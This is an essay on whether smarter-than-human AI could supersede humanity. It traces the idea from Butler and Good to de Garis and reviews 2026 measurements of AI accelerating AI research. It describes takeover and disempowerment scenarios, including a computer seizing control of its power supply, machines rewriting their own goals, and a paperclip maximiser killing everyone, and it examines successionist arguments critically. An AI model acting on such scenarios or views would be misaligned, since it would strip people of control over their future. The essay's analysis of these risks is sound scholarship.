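# Could Smarter Machines Supersede Humanity, and What Is Humanity For?

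## What would it mean for humanity to be superseded?

Humanity would be superseded if humans lost their place as the most capable beings on Earth and the ones who govern it, whether or not they survived. Philosophers and computer scientists discuss this mainly in connection with artificial intelligence (AI), because machines that outthink people in almost every field might come to run the world instead. Some writers regard that prospect as a disaster to prevent, others as a step forward. The dispute also raises the older question of whether humanity has a purpose, and whether that purpose gives it any reason to continue once something more intelligent exists.

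Writers on the subject often conflate three questions: what could happen, which is about technology and politics; what would be good, which is about ethics; and what humanity is for, if anything. The third is separate from the other two, since a species might have no purpose and still be well worth keeping.

### The basic terms

A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it and many writers use the term, is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is far from being a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. Bostrom also describes two varieties, as Sauchelli notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. A speed superintelligence does whatever a human intellect can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly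 smarter. Bostrom's definitions leave open whether such a mind would be made of silicon or living tissue, and whether it would feel anything.

"Intelligence" here means skill at choosing the means to achieve goals, whatever those goals are. According to what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Followers of Immanuel Kant may doubt this, since Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. But if the thesis is right, the builders of a very intelligent machine have to make sure it behaves well.

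Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Those aims can conflict, since a machine that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with its owner and hardly anyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence in small steps, extends the term to institutions. In that sense, a market or a state is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. Every AI system could therefore do what its owner asks while the economy as a whole stops serving people.

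A being is conscious if it has experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be that being, as there presumably is for a bat but not for a stone. A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, for example, while kicking a car wrongs at most its owner. Many philosophers think that only conscious beings can have moral status, but that is a theory about moral status, not part of its definition. A being also doesn't have to belong to humanity to have moral status. Sauchelli points to animals, some of which deserve moral consideration without being "some of us", and allows that AI systems might one day be in the same position.

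### Six outcomes

The possible outcomes differ in whether humans survive, who governs, and whether anyone is left who has experiences. In the table, a "successor" is a being or civilisation that takes humanity's place and continues some of what humanity did or valued.

| Outcome | Do humans survive? | Who governs? | Is anyone left who has experiences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence under human rule | Yes | Humans | Yes |
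| Disempowerment | Yes | Machines, or institutions that humans no longer steer | Yes |
| Merger with machines | Disputed | The merged beings | Yes, if consciousness outlasts the change |
| Extinction with conscious successors | No | The successors | Yes |
| Extinction with successors that feel nothing | No | The successors | Animals at most |
| Extinction with no successors | No | Nobody | Animals at most |

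Under coexistence, machines might outdo people at everything and still take instructions from them, as a civil servant might from a less able minister. Humans would no longer be the most capable beings on Earth, but they would still govern it, so they would be only partly superseded at most.

Disempowerment is a lasting state in which humans live on but no longer steer their own future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end human civilisation or human control of it, describes a case in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any real influence over where civilisation goes. The paper scores human influence from 0, no meaningful agency, to 1, strong and effective influence. A low score describes only one moment, and disempowerment is permanent only if there is also no realistic way ever to recover that influence. For example,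 a parliament might still vote every year on a budget that machines had drafted and that no member could understand, amend or do without. It would have formal authority but no influence. If its members could still train experts and take the work back, they would have delegated a great deal, but their disempowerment would not be permanent. The score also doesn't measure how influence is shared among people, so a single ruler in command of obedient machines might score about the same as a working democracy.

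Merger could mean gradually replacing people's bodies and brains with artificial parts, or scanning their brains and running the result on a computer, which is called uploading. Whether humans would survive this depends on what a human being is, and Sauchelli compares two theories. Animalism holds that each of us is a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. An uploaded mind is not an organism, so on this view the person has died, and the uploaded mind is something else that has their memories. The psychological approach holds that each of us is a mind or self, which lasts as long as enough of its memories, intentions, character and perhaps consciousness carry over. On most versions of this approach, a person could survive a change of body, and on some they could also survive being made of a different material. Other versions hold that the relevant mental states require living nervous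 tissue, so a mind on a chip would not be the same person.

Sauchelli tests the theories on a case in which the environment suddenly deteriorates and people can keep their brains working only by replacing the rest of their bodies with non-biological material. They do so, and some later choose to return to biological bodies. An animalist has to call the replacement extinction, even if it works perfectly. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would not call it that, and that they should adopt some version of the psychological approach.

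The two outcomes in which successors replace humans differ only in whether the successors are conscious, and they might look identical from outside. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, asks readers to imagine a world exactly like ours, with people who write poetry, do experiments and cheer for their teams, but who have no experiences. Philosophers call such beings zombies. Many people would say that nothing in that world has any value, because nobody can enjoy it. If machines that feel nothing replaced humans, they could still build observatories and form orchestras, and a visitor might mistake their world for a thriving civilisation.

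### Terminal and final extinction

Émile P. Torres, who writes on the history and ethics of human extinction, counts at least six meanings of the term, two of which matter most here. Terminal extinction is the permanent end of the human species, whether or not it leaves successors. Final extinction is the permanent end of the species with no successors. If humans died out and thinking machines carried on, the extinction would be terminal but not final, because the human line would, in a loose sense, continue.

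Torres adds normative extinction, in which humans leave successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. A common example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which kills everyone to use the atoms in their bodies. Torres classes this as terminal extinction without final extinction, since the machine comes after us, and as normative extinction, since the machine does nothing worth doing. This classification assumes that anything that comes after humanity is a successor. If a successor must also continue some of what humanity did or valued, a paperclip machine hardly qualifies, and the scenario counts as final extinction.

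Torres uses the distinction polemically. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Torres argues that most readers took "extinction" to mean the end of *Homo sapiens*, while some notable signatories come from movements that object only to final or normative extinction. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, also by Torres, applies the same distinction to people who would welcome the end of the species. Some want no successors, because they want to end all suffering or the damage that intelligent beings do to nature. Others would accept or even seek the end of *Homo sapiens* as long as something better replaces it.

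Torres understates how hard it is to establish how many people in the technology industry hold the second view. Torres grants that not every signatory shares it, and that the philosopher Toby Ord, a main target of Torres's criticism, never writes that the species should die out. Opposition to human extinction is still ambiguous, because two people can both say they oppose it and want opposite things for the people now alive and their children.

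### Existential risk

The idea of existential risk has the same ambiguity. Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for threats that could cause "our extinction" or destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. A later, influential definition, which Sauchelli quotes, omits "our" and defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development.

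That definition does not mention humans by name, and when it is applied to the six outcomes, the survival of *Homo sapiens* is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding an existential catastrophe. Suppose that humans die out and conscious machines flourish for a billion years. The machines originated on Earth and are intelligent, so if they count as life, Earth-originating intelligent life has not ended. Its potential for desirable development may also be intact, in which case the end of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe. Suppose instead that the machines feel nothing. Intelligence of a kind persists, but if value needs someone to experience it, the potential for anything desirable is gone, and the outcome is an existential catastrophe. Disempowerment can also be an existential catastrophe, even if every human is alive and well fed.

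Whether something fits the definition depends on what counts as "desirable", which facts alone can't settle. *Gradual Disempowerment* classes the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe without qualification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more cautious, and says the classification involves a judgment about which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent. The more cautious position is better. People who lived well forever under kind machines would certainly have lost self-government, but whether they had also lost most of what made their future worth having depends on how much self-government is worth, and we can't learn that by measuring influence.

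Other definitions of existential risk refer to humanity, so they depend on who belongs to it. Sauchelli cites three. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne define existential risk as the risk that humanity does not survive, and they count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as ways of not surviving. Hilary Greaves defines it as the permanent loss of a large part of humanity's expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its likelihood. Greaves adds that evolution into a new species would not in itself be cause for concern. Ord goes further and includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to, which might include machines.

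Sauchelli thinks it is difficult to widen the circle of who counts as "us" enough to include our descendants without also including the AI systems that people fear. Animalism excludes every non-biological machine, even if it is extended to cover later species descended from ours. On a psychological theory that ignores what a mind is made of, a superintelligence with the right sort of consciousness and mental continuity could be one of us, so "we" might not have died out even if only such minds remained. Sauchelli doubts that present AI systems qualify, because it is not clear that the right kind of consciousness can exist in digital form.

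In *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes that philosophers have no clear agreement on what the word means. According to Sauchelli, she proposes defining it as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, because it may matter to us that human bodies are the ones achieving things. By that definition, no machine could take our place. Sauchelli is unpersuaded and wants a stronger reason why bodily kinship should guide our choices. In choosing a definition, each side is also deciding which loss would be worth mourning.

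A takeover isn't acceptable just because one of these definitions doesn't count it as an existential catastrophe. If machines killed eight billion people and then built a splendid civilisation, they would still have committed the largest murder in history. Bostrom's definition concerns only how the long-run future turns out, so wrongs done on the way there have to be judged separately.

### The argument in four steps

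One argument ties these matters together. Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist, is among those who have pressed a version of it.

1. People can build machines far smarter than themselves.
2. Such machines could take humanity's place.
3. So people must ask whether humanity should continue, and to what end.
4. That question is as weighty as nuclear war or ecological collapse.

The first two premises are factual claims about what engineers can make and what would follow. A person may accept one without the other. For example, very intelligent machines might leave humans in charge if alignment succeeds. In the second premise, "take humanity's place" covers both disempowerment and extinction, so good evidence that people could gradually become irrelevant is not evidence that they could all die.

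The third premise is about value, and the first two do not justify its "so". That something could happen does not by itself oblige anyone to ask whether it should. That step also assumes that people have some say in the outcome. If they had none, asking whether humanity should continue would be like asking whether the sun should burn out. Asking "to what end" also assumes that humanity has a purpose, though someone who thinks that species have no purposes can drop those words and keep the rest. The meaning of "continue" depends on whether the speaker has terminal or final extinction in mind.

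The fourth premise mixes fact and value. How likely each catastrophe is and how many people it would kill are factual matters, but weighing the loss of the human species against a ruined climate or a burnt continent requires a value judgment. The premise also compares a question with two dangers, and a question can matter for reasons other than danger. Hardly anyone thinks a nuclear war would be an improvement, so the difficulty is preventing one. Supersession, however, has sincere defenders. Their view, successionism, holds that artificial minds should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. People therefore have to decide whether supersession would be acceptable, and that decision could be momentous even if the machines proved less dangerous than nuclear weapons.

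## Who raised the question, and what did they argue?

The four-step argument took more than a century to develop, and few of its contributors were philosophers. Samuel Butler, an early source of the claim that machines would replace humanity, was farming sheep in New Zealand at the time and later became a novelist.

### Butler, Turing and Vonnegut

Butler made the claim in June 1863, in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper that he signed "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* applies Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. Butler argues that elaborate machines descend from simple ones such as the lever, just as the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. In his account, human choice takes the place of natural selection, because people keep and copy the machines that serve them best. He adds that machines change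 much faster than animals, and that people are steadily giving them the power to regulate themselves. He expects this power to do for machines what intellect did for humans, and concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". The botanist Asa Gray had already compared technology with evolution in 1860, according to the history *Babbage Meets Darwin*, but Butler was among the first to ask what evolving machines would mean for humanity.

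Butler expects machines to keep people as people now keep horses and dogs, well fed and kindly treated, because machines need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. He concludes that their interests and ours are inseparable. He grants that machines might one day reproduce without help, though he thinks this is very far off, and his reason for expecting kindness would no longer hold if they did.

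Butler ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately. If that is impossible, he writes, then our servitude has already begun. It is hard to know how seriously to take this, since he also finds an evolutionary vestige on the bowl of his tobacco pipe. In any case, dependence doesn't imply servitude, because people also depend on wheat without being governed by it.

Computers existed by 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) wrote *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He predicted that once machines began to think they would soon outstrip human powers, and said that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, the novel that grew out of Butler's letter. In another warning from that year, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing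 said that even if people kept thinking machines subservient, for instance by cutting their power at strategic moments, we should "as a species, feel greatly humbled". He therefore expected people to lose standing even if they kept control.

Kurt Vonnegut based his novel *Player Piano* (1952) on a similarly humbling experience. *Sensational Implications*, Morse's essay on the novel, recounts that while working for General Electric, Vonnegut saw a milling machine run by punch cards do the job as well as most machinists, who were then very well paid. In the novel, a giant computer named EPICAC plans the American economy, and most people have little useful to do. An American official offers to modernise the country of a visiting ruler, the Shah of Bratpuhr. The Shah replies, through his interpreter, "would you ask EPICAC what people are for?" Rebels in fancy dress block the road just then, and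 he gets no answer.

The Shah assumes that a machine could know what people are for. Vonnegut returned to that idea in *The Sirens of Titan* (1959), in a passage that Morse quotes. A race of creatures builds machines to free itself for higher purposes, but finds no purpose high enough. The creatures then tell the machines to work out what their highest purpose could be. When the machines report that the creatures have no purpose, the creatures begin killing one another.

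The exact question "What is humanity for?" has no known author. The Shah's question is a close early version, but Vonnegut didn't use that exact wording, and neither did Clarke or de Garis in the essays and papers that made their views known.

### Good's last invention

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow, after which nobody would need to work. In an early statement of the alignment problem, he wrote that this could lead to utopia or to the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

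*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes the route in more detail. Good thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one with that of the baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He wanted a single machine under United Nations control, and supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would decide to merge.

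The argument took its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

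Good concludes that the first such machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The premises imply that better machines would follow, but not how quickly. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All the redesigns together would then take no more than two years, so progress would be explosive until it reached some physical limit. If each redesign instead takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements come first, ten redesigns would take 1,023 years. Whether an explosion happens depends on which pattern is closer to the truth, which is an empirical question, though Good called the explosion unquestionable. An editor's note to the 1962 essay had already suggested that some scientific problems might hold up even a very capable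 machine for a very long time.

Good argued in his 1965 paper that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He was not arguing for caution, because he thought delay was dangerous too.

### Clarke and Moravec

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke took up Good's argument in *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay that *Playboy* published in December 1968. Clarke thinks machines could surpass the brain even if they work differently, since aeroplanes fly better than birds. He quotes Good's line about the last invention but leaves out the condition that the machine be docile. Good had also compared building the machine to playing with fire, which once helped humans keep the other animals at bay, and Clarke replies that this time humans may be in the animals' position.

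Clarke's main point starts from the word "need" in Good's line. Perhaps 99 per cent of the people who have ever lived had, out of necessity, no choice about how to spend their lives. Machines that did all the work would remove that necessity, and people would have to choose. Clarke says the greatest virtue of the ultraintelligent machine may be that it will force us to think about the purpose and meaning of human existence, just as thermonuclear weapons made us face the realities of war after 5,000 years of "pious jabber".

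Clarke asks how many people would be optimal in a world that machines run. He notes that zero is a possible answer, but settles on no more than about a million. He bases the figure on a remark by the astronomer Fred Hoyle that the world needs no more people than one could get to know in a lifetime. Clarke puts that number at 10,000 to 100,000, then adds a generous allowance. He considers how many people the world would have a use for, but not whether the others would have enjoyed their lives.

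Clarke pictures a few nomadic humans on an Earth that has mostly gone back to wilderness, while the machines pursue their own culture in orbit or under the sea. The two societies might coexist for centuries, as the Amish do with the rest of Pennsylvania, until the machines perhaps leave for the stars. The essay closes with a story by Fredric Brown in which someone asks a supercomputer whether there is a God. The computer makes sure that humans no longer control its power supply and replies, "Now there is." Clarke suggests that our role on this planet may be "not to worship God—but to create him", after which our work will be done and it will be time to play.

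Clarke gives no argument that creating a godlike machine is humanity's role. Earlier in the essay he makes fun of people who claim to know what humans were meant to do, such as an old lady who objected to space travel because God meant us to stay at home and watch television. His own suggestion is a claim of the same kind. Humans may be able to create such a machine, but that doesn't make it their role, any more than being able to start a nuclear war makes that their role. He does at least have people carry on and enjoy themselves after they have made their god.

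In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that robots would evolve into a series of new artificial species, starting around 2030 to 2040. He described them as the children of human minds, who would eventually seek their own fortunes while their parents faded away. The comparison depends on machines inheriting whatever makes people content to leave the world to their children. Parents also usually expect their descendants to be human, and the robots would not be.

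Moravec thought people might be able to join the smarter machines by becoming machines themselves. He imagined surgeons replacing the neurons of a conscious brain one at a time with electronic parts that behave exactly as the neurons did. The person acts normally throughout and ends up with an electronic brain. Moravec concluded that consciousness had passed into a computer and so doesn't depend on biology. But the person would go on saying "I feel fine" even if all experience were fading, because the new parts reproduce the old behaviour exactly. The thought experiment therefore doesn't show whether experience continues or fades.

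### De Garis and the dominant species

Hugo de Garis, who built artificial brains for a living, thought the prospect of machines superseding humanity would lead to war. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), an article for *AI Magazine*, he predicted that within a human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways. He called these machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He expected the politics of the twenty-first century to center on who or what was to be the dominant species, and he called for a world conference on the question.

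In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), written for a philosophy journal, de Garis compares AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. He says that when physicists learned how to split the uranium atom, very few of them thought hard about what life with nuclear weapons would be like, and he feared that his own colleagues were rushing ahead in the same way. He is a little unfair to the physicists, since Leo Szilard and a few others tried in 1939 to keep work on chain reactions out of the journals, but their failure if anything supports his worry.

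De Garis adds that an atomic bomb has the enormous advantage of being "totally stupid", because human beings control it. An artilect that turned against humanity would make its own decisions. Intelligence might also make a machine safer, though, because an artilect could decide to spare people and a bomb can't. The comparison therefore depends on what the artilect would want.

De Garis thinks nobody could know how an artilect would treat humans. Human genes fix the basic design of the brain, while an artilect could experiment on its own design and keep the changes that worked. People would not be clever enough to foresee the results. The machine's "moral circuits" might change too, and an artilect that had lost its sympathy for humans might treat them as humans treat mosquitoes or cattle. He thinks giving it a moral code at the start, such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, would be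 useless because random changes could undo it.

The weak point in de Garis's argument is the word "random". He sees that a machine needs a standard for judging whether a change is an improvement, and that it has no higher standard for judging changes to its highest one. He suggests that survival may be the only standard left, as it is in biology. But a machine could also test each proposed change against the goals it already has, which would give it a reason to reject any change that would replace them. If so, the goals that people give it at the start matter far more than de Garis allows. He also accepts that people will build intelligent machines that stay obedient, but says that these are not artilects in his sense of the word. His claim that artilects are beyond control is therefore partly true by definition, and whether anyone has to build one remains an open question.

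De Garis doubted that governments could stop the development of smarter machines. Each military power would fear that the other side was making smarter soldier robots, he argued, and only some kind of world government could enforce a ban. He then raised the ethical question of whether a ban that worked should last for ever. He suggested that humanity might have a moral duty to begin the next major phase of evolution, in which case refusing would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale.

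### How far beyond us?

By 2008 de Garis was directing an artificial-brain project in Xiamen, China. In *The Artilect War*, a conference paper from that year, he tries to calculate how far artilects would surpass people.

He starts with the brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons. Each connects to about 10⁴ others, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. He then imagines a hand-held device of 10²⁴ atoms that stores one bit on each atom. If every atom can switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the device performs 10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ switches a second, which he gives as roughly 10⁴⁰. An artilect the size of an asteroid would have the computing capacity of a trillion such devices.

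| Processor | Bit operations per second | Multiple of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Hand-held artilect | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |

The division is correct, but it compares switching rates, and de Garis then describes the result as "mental capacities" trillions of trillions of times above the human level. That doesn't follow. He notes in his own paper that the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to 10¹⁶ operations a second but were far from intelligent by human standards. He says that an artilect would be godlike only if neuroscience could show how to make it intelligent, and in the profile *Hugo de Garis* he admits that we "haven't a clue how the brain works".

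Chess shows how little speed can achieve by itself. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that tries every possibility has to do 35 times as much work for each extra move it looks ahead, counting each player's move separately. A computer 10²⁴ times faster would see only about 15 moves further, because seeing 16 moves further would take more than 10²⁴ times as much work. Better methods of choosing which moves to examine matter a great deal, and faster switching doesn't provide them. Machines with good enough methods might therefore surpass people on much slower hardware than de Garis imagined, so the flaw in his arithmetic is no reason to feel safe.

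Heat is another difficulty. Ordinary computers erase information, and at room temperature each erased bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. At 10⁴⁰ bits a second, the hand-held device would give off more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. De Garis knows that such circuits would explode, so he relies on reversible computing, which in principle avoids this heat by never erasing anything. Nobody has built a reversible computer near that scale.

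He expected storage to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, based on an extension of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. His forecast of a trillion trillion bits, or about 125 billion terabytes, was too high by a factor of about six billion, as the largest hard disks on sale in 2020 held around 20 terabytes. Physicists at IBM stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but only in a laboratory, at close to absolute zero.

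### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis expects humanity to divide into Cosmists, who want to build artilects; Terrans, who want to prevent it; and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

De Garis gives the Cosmists six arguments. Three of them, based on human curiosity, economic momentum and military rivalry, are reasons to expect that people will build artilects, but they don't show that people should. The other three concern meaning. Human beings live for about 80 years in a universe billions of years old, and the Cosmists want to create something that can explore and understand it. In doing so they would satisfy a religious impulse without believing anything unscientific, and fulfil humanity's destiny as a "stepping stone" to a higher form of being. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* likewise describes Cosmism, an earlier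 name for successionism, as a religion compatible with modern science.

The appeal to cosmic scale is weaker than it sounds. If a life of 80 years is too short to matter beside billions of years, an asteroid-sized machine is also too small to matter beside a trillion trillion stars. Cosmists have a stronger argument in the duty de Garis proposed in 1990, because it concerns what greater minds might achieve rather than their size. But they still need a reason to think those achievements would be worth the risk to everyone else.

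The Terrans' best argument rests on that risk. They say Cosmists who build artilects gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it, which would be wrong even if disaster were fairly unlikely. They also argue that nobody could predict how such complex machines would behave. De Garis gives them a less respectable motive too, visceral horror at the thought of their children turning into something alien.

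From there the Terrans conclude that mass murder is justified. They argue that once artilects exist it will be too late to fight them, so the Terrans must strike first, and they would rather kill a few million Cosmists than lose billions of people. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, killing 5 million would save more lives than it took, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by a little more than 0.06 percentage points. A calculation that justifies so much killing for so small a change in the odds deserves suspicion. The calculation also fails by de Garis's own account, because he expects the Cosmists to see the attack coming and arm themselves, and the war to kill billions. If the war killed 4 billion, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 50 percentage points.

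He estimates the death toll by extrapolating from past wars: about 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are too few to establish a trend.

Cyborgs want to experience greater intelligence instead of watching machines acquire it. Some think this would also prevent the war, because if everyone became an artilect, nobody would be left to fight over whether to build them. The proposal works only if everyone accepts it, and the Terrans would not, because to them a brain with enough machinery added hardly differs from an artilect. Seeing Cyborgs in daily life would make the Terrans more likely to attack.

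The two main camps might also live apart. In 1990 de Garis suggested moving the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their machines there, although the artilects might come back. Finney points out in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), a post to an online discussion, that Moravec had a similar hope. Moravec thought that AIs in space might leave Earth alone for some time, but he expected this to be temporary.

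De Garis usually ended his talks with a vote on whether humanity should build "godlike massively intelligent machines" despite the risk that the machines might decide to wipe it out. The audience generally split about evenly, or 60 to 40 one way or the other. The voters had just heard him speak, and he doesn't say how many there were. The question didn't specify how large the risk was, so someone who thought it was one in a million and someone who would accept even odds could both vote yes.

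De Garis thinks the even split will make the conflict more bitter. But he also reports that most people, himself included, are highly ambivalent about artilects. That counts against his forecast, because people who see both sides are less likely to kill each other over the question than people who have made up their minds.

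## Could machines displace people, and how?

Good and de Garis had to guess how fast machines would improve. Researchers can now measure some of that improvement, because AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones and have begun to publish figures on how well this works. The figures help test the first premise of the four-step argument, that people can build machines far smarter than themselves, but they don't directly test the second, that such machines could take humanity's place.

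### How AI could speed up its own progress

AI companies improve their models in a cycle. Researchers think of a change, code it, test it on a large cluster of computers, study the result and decide what to try next. The changes that work go into the next model. If the current model can do part of this work, the next one arrives sooner, and if that one can do more of it, its successor arrives sooner still. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* warns that each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next.

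"RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term for the end point of this process, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company says it hasn't reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable.

As with Good's redesigns, the cycle gets faster only if research speeds up more quickly than improvements get harder to find. Waiting for experiments also limits the speedup. Imagine a project that takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 50 thinking and coding and 50 waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the thinking and coding 12 times faster, the project still takes about 54 days, which is less than a twofold speedup. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, the project would still take 50 days.

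This may reconcile two figures from Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Yet the test scores of Anthropic's models were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. However, the even split between thinking and waiting is invented. The staff may also have overestimated their gains, since the figure of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews.

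Computing power is scarce as well. Copies of a model that design experiments need the same chips as the experiments, and new chip factories and power stations take years to build. Work in the physical world can be even slower. Smarter designers can't speed up a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

Good judgement loosens these limits, because a researcher who picks the right experiment wastes less time on wrong ones. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice held up against the human's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

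METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got less impressive results when it measured what a research budget buys. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, in which AI models tried to shorten the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% of speed took about $2,500 worth of their labour. With up to $10,000 to spend on each attempt, the two best AI models gained about 1% and 1.5%. In this test, AI was cheaper than human labour only for budgets of $3,300 at most, and larger budgets achieved more when spent on people. Newer models may do better.

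### What the measurements showed by late 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run an AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to work that takes skilled people two hours, though the system may finish it in a few minutes. It also doesn't mean the system has an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

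In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A working year of about 2,000 hours is 74 times 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings, which would take about 22 months. If the trend holds, AI systems will succeed at half of such year-long tasks by the autumn of 2028.

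The trend doesn't depend much on how METR timed its human testers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for failed human attempts and other uncertainties, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error that large would move the 2028 date by only about four months.

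A bigger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on the company's own research tasks that take a human two to four hours, its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. They were still failing more than half the time on work far shorter than 27 hours. But they improved quickly, and the October agents succeeded on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, a higher rate than the March agents managed on tasks half as long.

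Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* requires 80% reliability instead of 50%, and puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for real work inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Getting from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours would take almost 13 doublings, or nearly four years at METR's pace, but Naam finds that the horizon inside OpenAI has been growing much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Some of the difference comes from his stricter reliability standard, but an employer who has to find and fix the failures will care about reliability too.

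In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Humans were still involved in every area measured. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages and ratings from its own models, so outsiders can't easily check it. The estimate also measures work rather than progress, and one good idea can contribute more to progress than a month of routine coding.

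METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to find out how much progress had sped up. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have improved its models 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the report's main conclusions.

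Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. There is good evidence that AI now helps to build AI, but much weaker evidence that the process will keep accelerating.

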